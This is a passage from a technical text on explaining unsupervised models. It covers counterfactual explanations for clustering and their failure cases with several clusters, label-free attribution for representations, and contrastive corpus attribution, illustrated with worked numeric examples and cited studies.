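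With more than two clusters, a point that crosses the boundary between two of them may not land in the intended one. In the three-centroid example, the point (−1.5, 5) belongs to the cluster at (0, 6). The formula for reaching the cluster at (4, 0) gives the point (0.5, 2), which is equally far from those two centroids but much closer to (0, 0). The nearest point in the target cluster is (2, 3), on its edge. Its squared distance from the original point is 16.25, while the formula gives 13.

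In *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering*, Fawley and de Amorim (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing the two-cluster formula with a search over the target cluster's entire region. Across ten datasets and more than 26 million combinations of point and target, the formula missed the target in 19.4% of cases. One diabetes dataset supplied almost all of these combinations, but the average over the datasets was similar, at 16.7%. For the wholesale customers, split into three clusters, the miss rate was 21%. The error never occurred with two clusters. It also cannot occur if the user only wants to leave the current cluster and picks the nearest boundary, because the path to that boundary crosses no other.

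The smallest change is often impractical because it spreads over many features. In the main tests, Fawley and de Amorim's smallest-change counterfactuals altered at least 99.4% of the features on average. To change fewer features, their second version starts with the feature the clustering weights most heavily and adds others only as needed. There may still be no solution if some features must stay fixed. With three quarters of the features fixed at random, this version succeeded in 89% of cases on breast cancer data but only 24% on measurements of iris flowers.

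For models without a simple boundary, Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues (2024) use a soft score to guide the search for counterfactuals (*Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models*). The score reflects how close a candidate is to the target cluster. They report that using it significantly improved the results on five datasets and two clustering algorithms.

Counterfactuals can distinguish the anomalies (2, −2) and (4, 4), whose relevance scores were almost identical in the SVM with three support vectors on the diagonal. At (2, −2), changing either feature alone can lower the outlierness from 5.1 to 1.1. At (4, 4), changing one feature can lower it only to 3.1. An analyst who tries changing one feature at a time would learn that a single wrong value could explain the first anomaly but not the second. The analyst still could not tell which of the two values at (2, −2) is wrong.

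### Explaining a representation without labels

Some models output only a representation, a list of numbers that other applications use, and no single number in it has a clear meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, turn the representation $f$ into one quantity by comparing it with itself. They hold the representation of the point $x$ fixed and measure how similar the representation of a varying input $\tilde x$ is to it:

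$$g_x(\tilde x)=\langle f(x),f(\tilde x)\rangle.$$

Standard methods such as integrated gradients or SHAP can then explain this function at $\tilde x=x$. The explanation gives the most weight to strongly active components of the representation and none to inactive ones. If the method's scores are complete, they sum to the squared length of the representation minus a baseline.

Label-free attribution explains what a representation contains, which may have little to do with what separates one point from another. If the representation is the features themselves and the reference point is zero, each feature of the point (1, 1) scores 1. The calculation doesn't use the centroids, so feature 2 counts as much as feature 1 even though it doesn't affect the k-means assignment here. Features that have the same value for all points can also dominate. If we added a third feature with the value 3 for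 every point and centroid, it would receive 9 of the total score of 11, although its relevance for the cluster assignment would be zero.

Crabbé and van der Schaar note that earlier uses of LRP without labels covered only particular settings, such as clustering and similarity, and depended on how the network was written. Their method works with any representation and leaves the choice of attribution method open. They also adapt methods that rank training examples by their influence, but point out that an autoencoder's training error depends on the whole network, while users often keep only the first half, the encoder. An example that influences the error may therefore matter less for the representation they use.

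Holding one input fixed also doesn't show how the parts of the two inputs match. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, explains that a similarity score depends on products of features from both texts, so scores for single features are not enough to explain it. BiLRP shows these matches by scoring pairs of features.

*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) restores the comparison that self-similarity lacks. The user chooses a group of examples, called the corpus, and a second group to contrast it with, called the foil. The method then explains how much more similar the point's representation is to the corpus than to the foil.

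This comes close to explaining a cluster. If we measure similarity by the inner product and choose the members of two clusters as corpus and foil, the average similarities depend only on the centroids, and the quantity to explain becomes $\langle f(x),\mu_c-\mu_k\rangle$. In the two-centroid example, integrated gradients from the midpoint (2, 0) give scores of 4 and 0, half the relevance scores for the cluster. But the published method uses cosine similarity, which compares only directions. Members of a cluster centred on (0, 0) lie in all directions from the origin, so their average similarity to a point can be close to zero even when the point is among them.

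The foil affects the scores in the same way as a competing cluster. If the cluster at (0, 6) replaces the one at (4, 0) as the foil and the reference point is again the midpoint, the scores for the point (1, 1) become 0 and 12. The k-means model supplies the competing clusters, but here the user has to choose the foil. Scores computed with a foil drawn from all the data would mean something different from scores computed with one drawn from the most similar group.
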